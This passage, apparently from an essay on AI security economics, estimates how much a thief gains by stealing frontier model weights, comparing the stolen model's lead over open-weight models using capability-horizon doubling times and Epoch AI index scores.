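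Half is probably too high for today's models. Improving the copy means inventing post-training methods, which Sol and Fable 5 failed to do in Epoch's test. The thief would also have to supply the training code and data. But as a follower, the thief can read what others publish and aim for results known to be possible.

A model's ability to speed up research makes it worth stealing, but it also helps the owner move ahead of an unused copy faster. The copy holds its value if the thief has the chips and staff to use it. Otherwise, a very capable stolen model could be worth less after six months than a weaker one would have been a few years earlier, when progress was slower.

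### What open-weight models already offer

How quickly a stolen model falls behind its owner's newer models matters to a state that wants to catch up. For any thief, the immediate gain is how much better the stolen model is than the best open-weight model, since the thief could use the open-weight model with working code and no risk of retaliation.

Lifland and colleagues reported a four-month lag for Chinese models, which include the strongest open ones. At that lag, and with horizons now doubling every 3.6 months, the stolen model's horizon is 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.2, times as long as that of the strongest open models. If open models keep improving at the same pace, they reach the stolen model's level four months after the theft. An unreleased model has a longer lead. The table assumes that the thief needs a month to get the copy running.

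| What the thief takes | Lead over open models | Horizon compared with the best open model | Months of use before open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model released that day | 4 months | 2.2 times | 3 |
| A model used only inside the laboratory, 2 months before release | 6 months | 3.2 times | 5 |
| A model used only inside the laboratory, 5 months before release | 9 months | 5.7 times | 8 |

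Epoch AI's index gives a second measure of the same gap. Scores rose 7.4 points in six months, from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. At that rate, a four-month lead equals about five points. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 also raised the record by five points, from 169 to 174. By this measure, stealing a newly released model would help a user of open models about as much as that release helped Anthropic's customers.

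Averages like these can hide large differences in particular skills. On the test of flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by much more than a lag of a few months would suggest. If research ability is similarly uneven, a stolen model could be worth far more than its average lead implies. It could also be worth less, because the best closed and open models may be equally poor at choosing problems.

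A laboratory could measure how much of the speedup an open-weight model would provide by giving the same researchers a closed model for some projects and an open one for others, then comparing their progress. METR's study can't show this because it compares Anthropic with its own past. If an open model gave Anthropic's researchers most of the same gain, a thief would have little reason to steal the weights and more reason to go after the people and the tooling.
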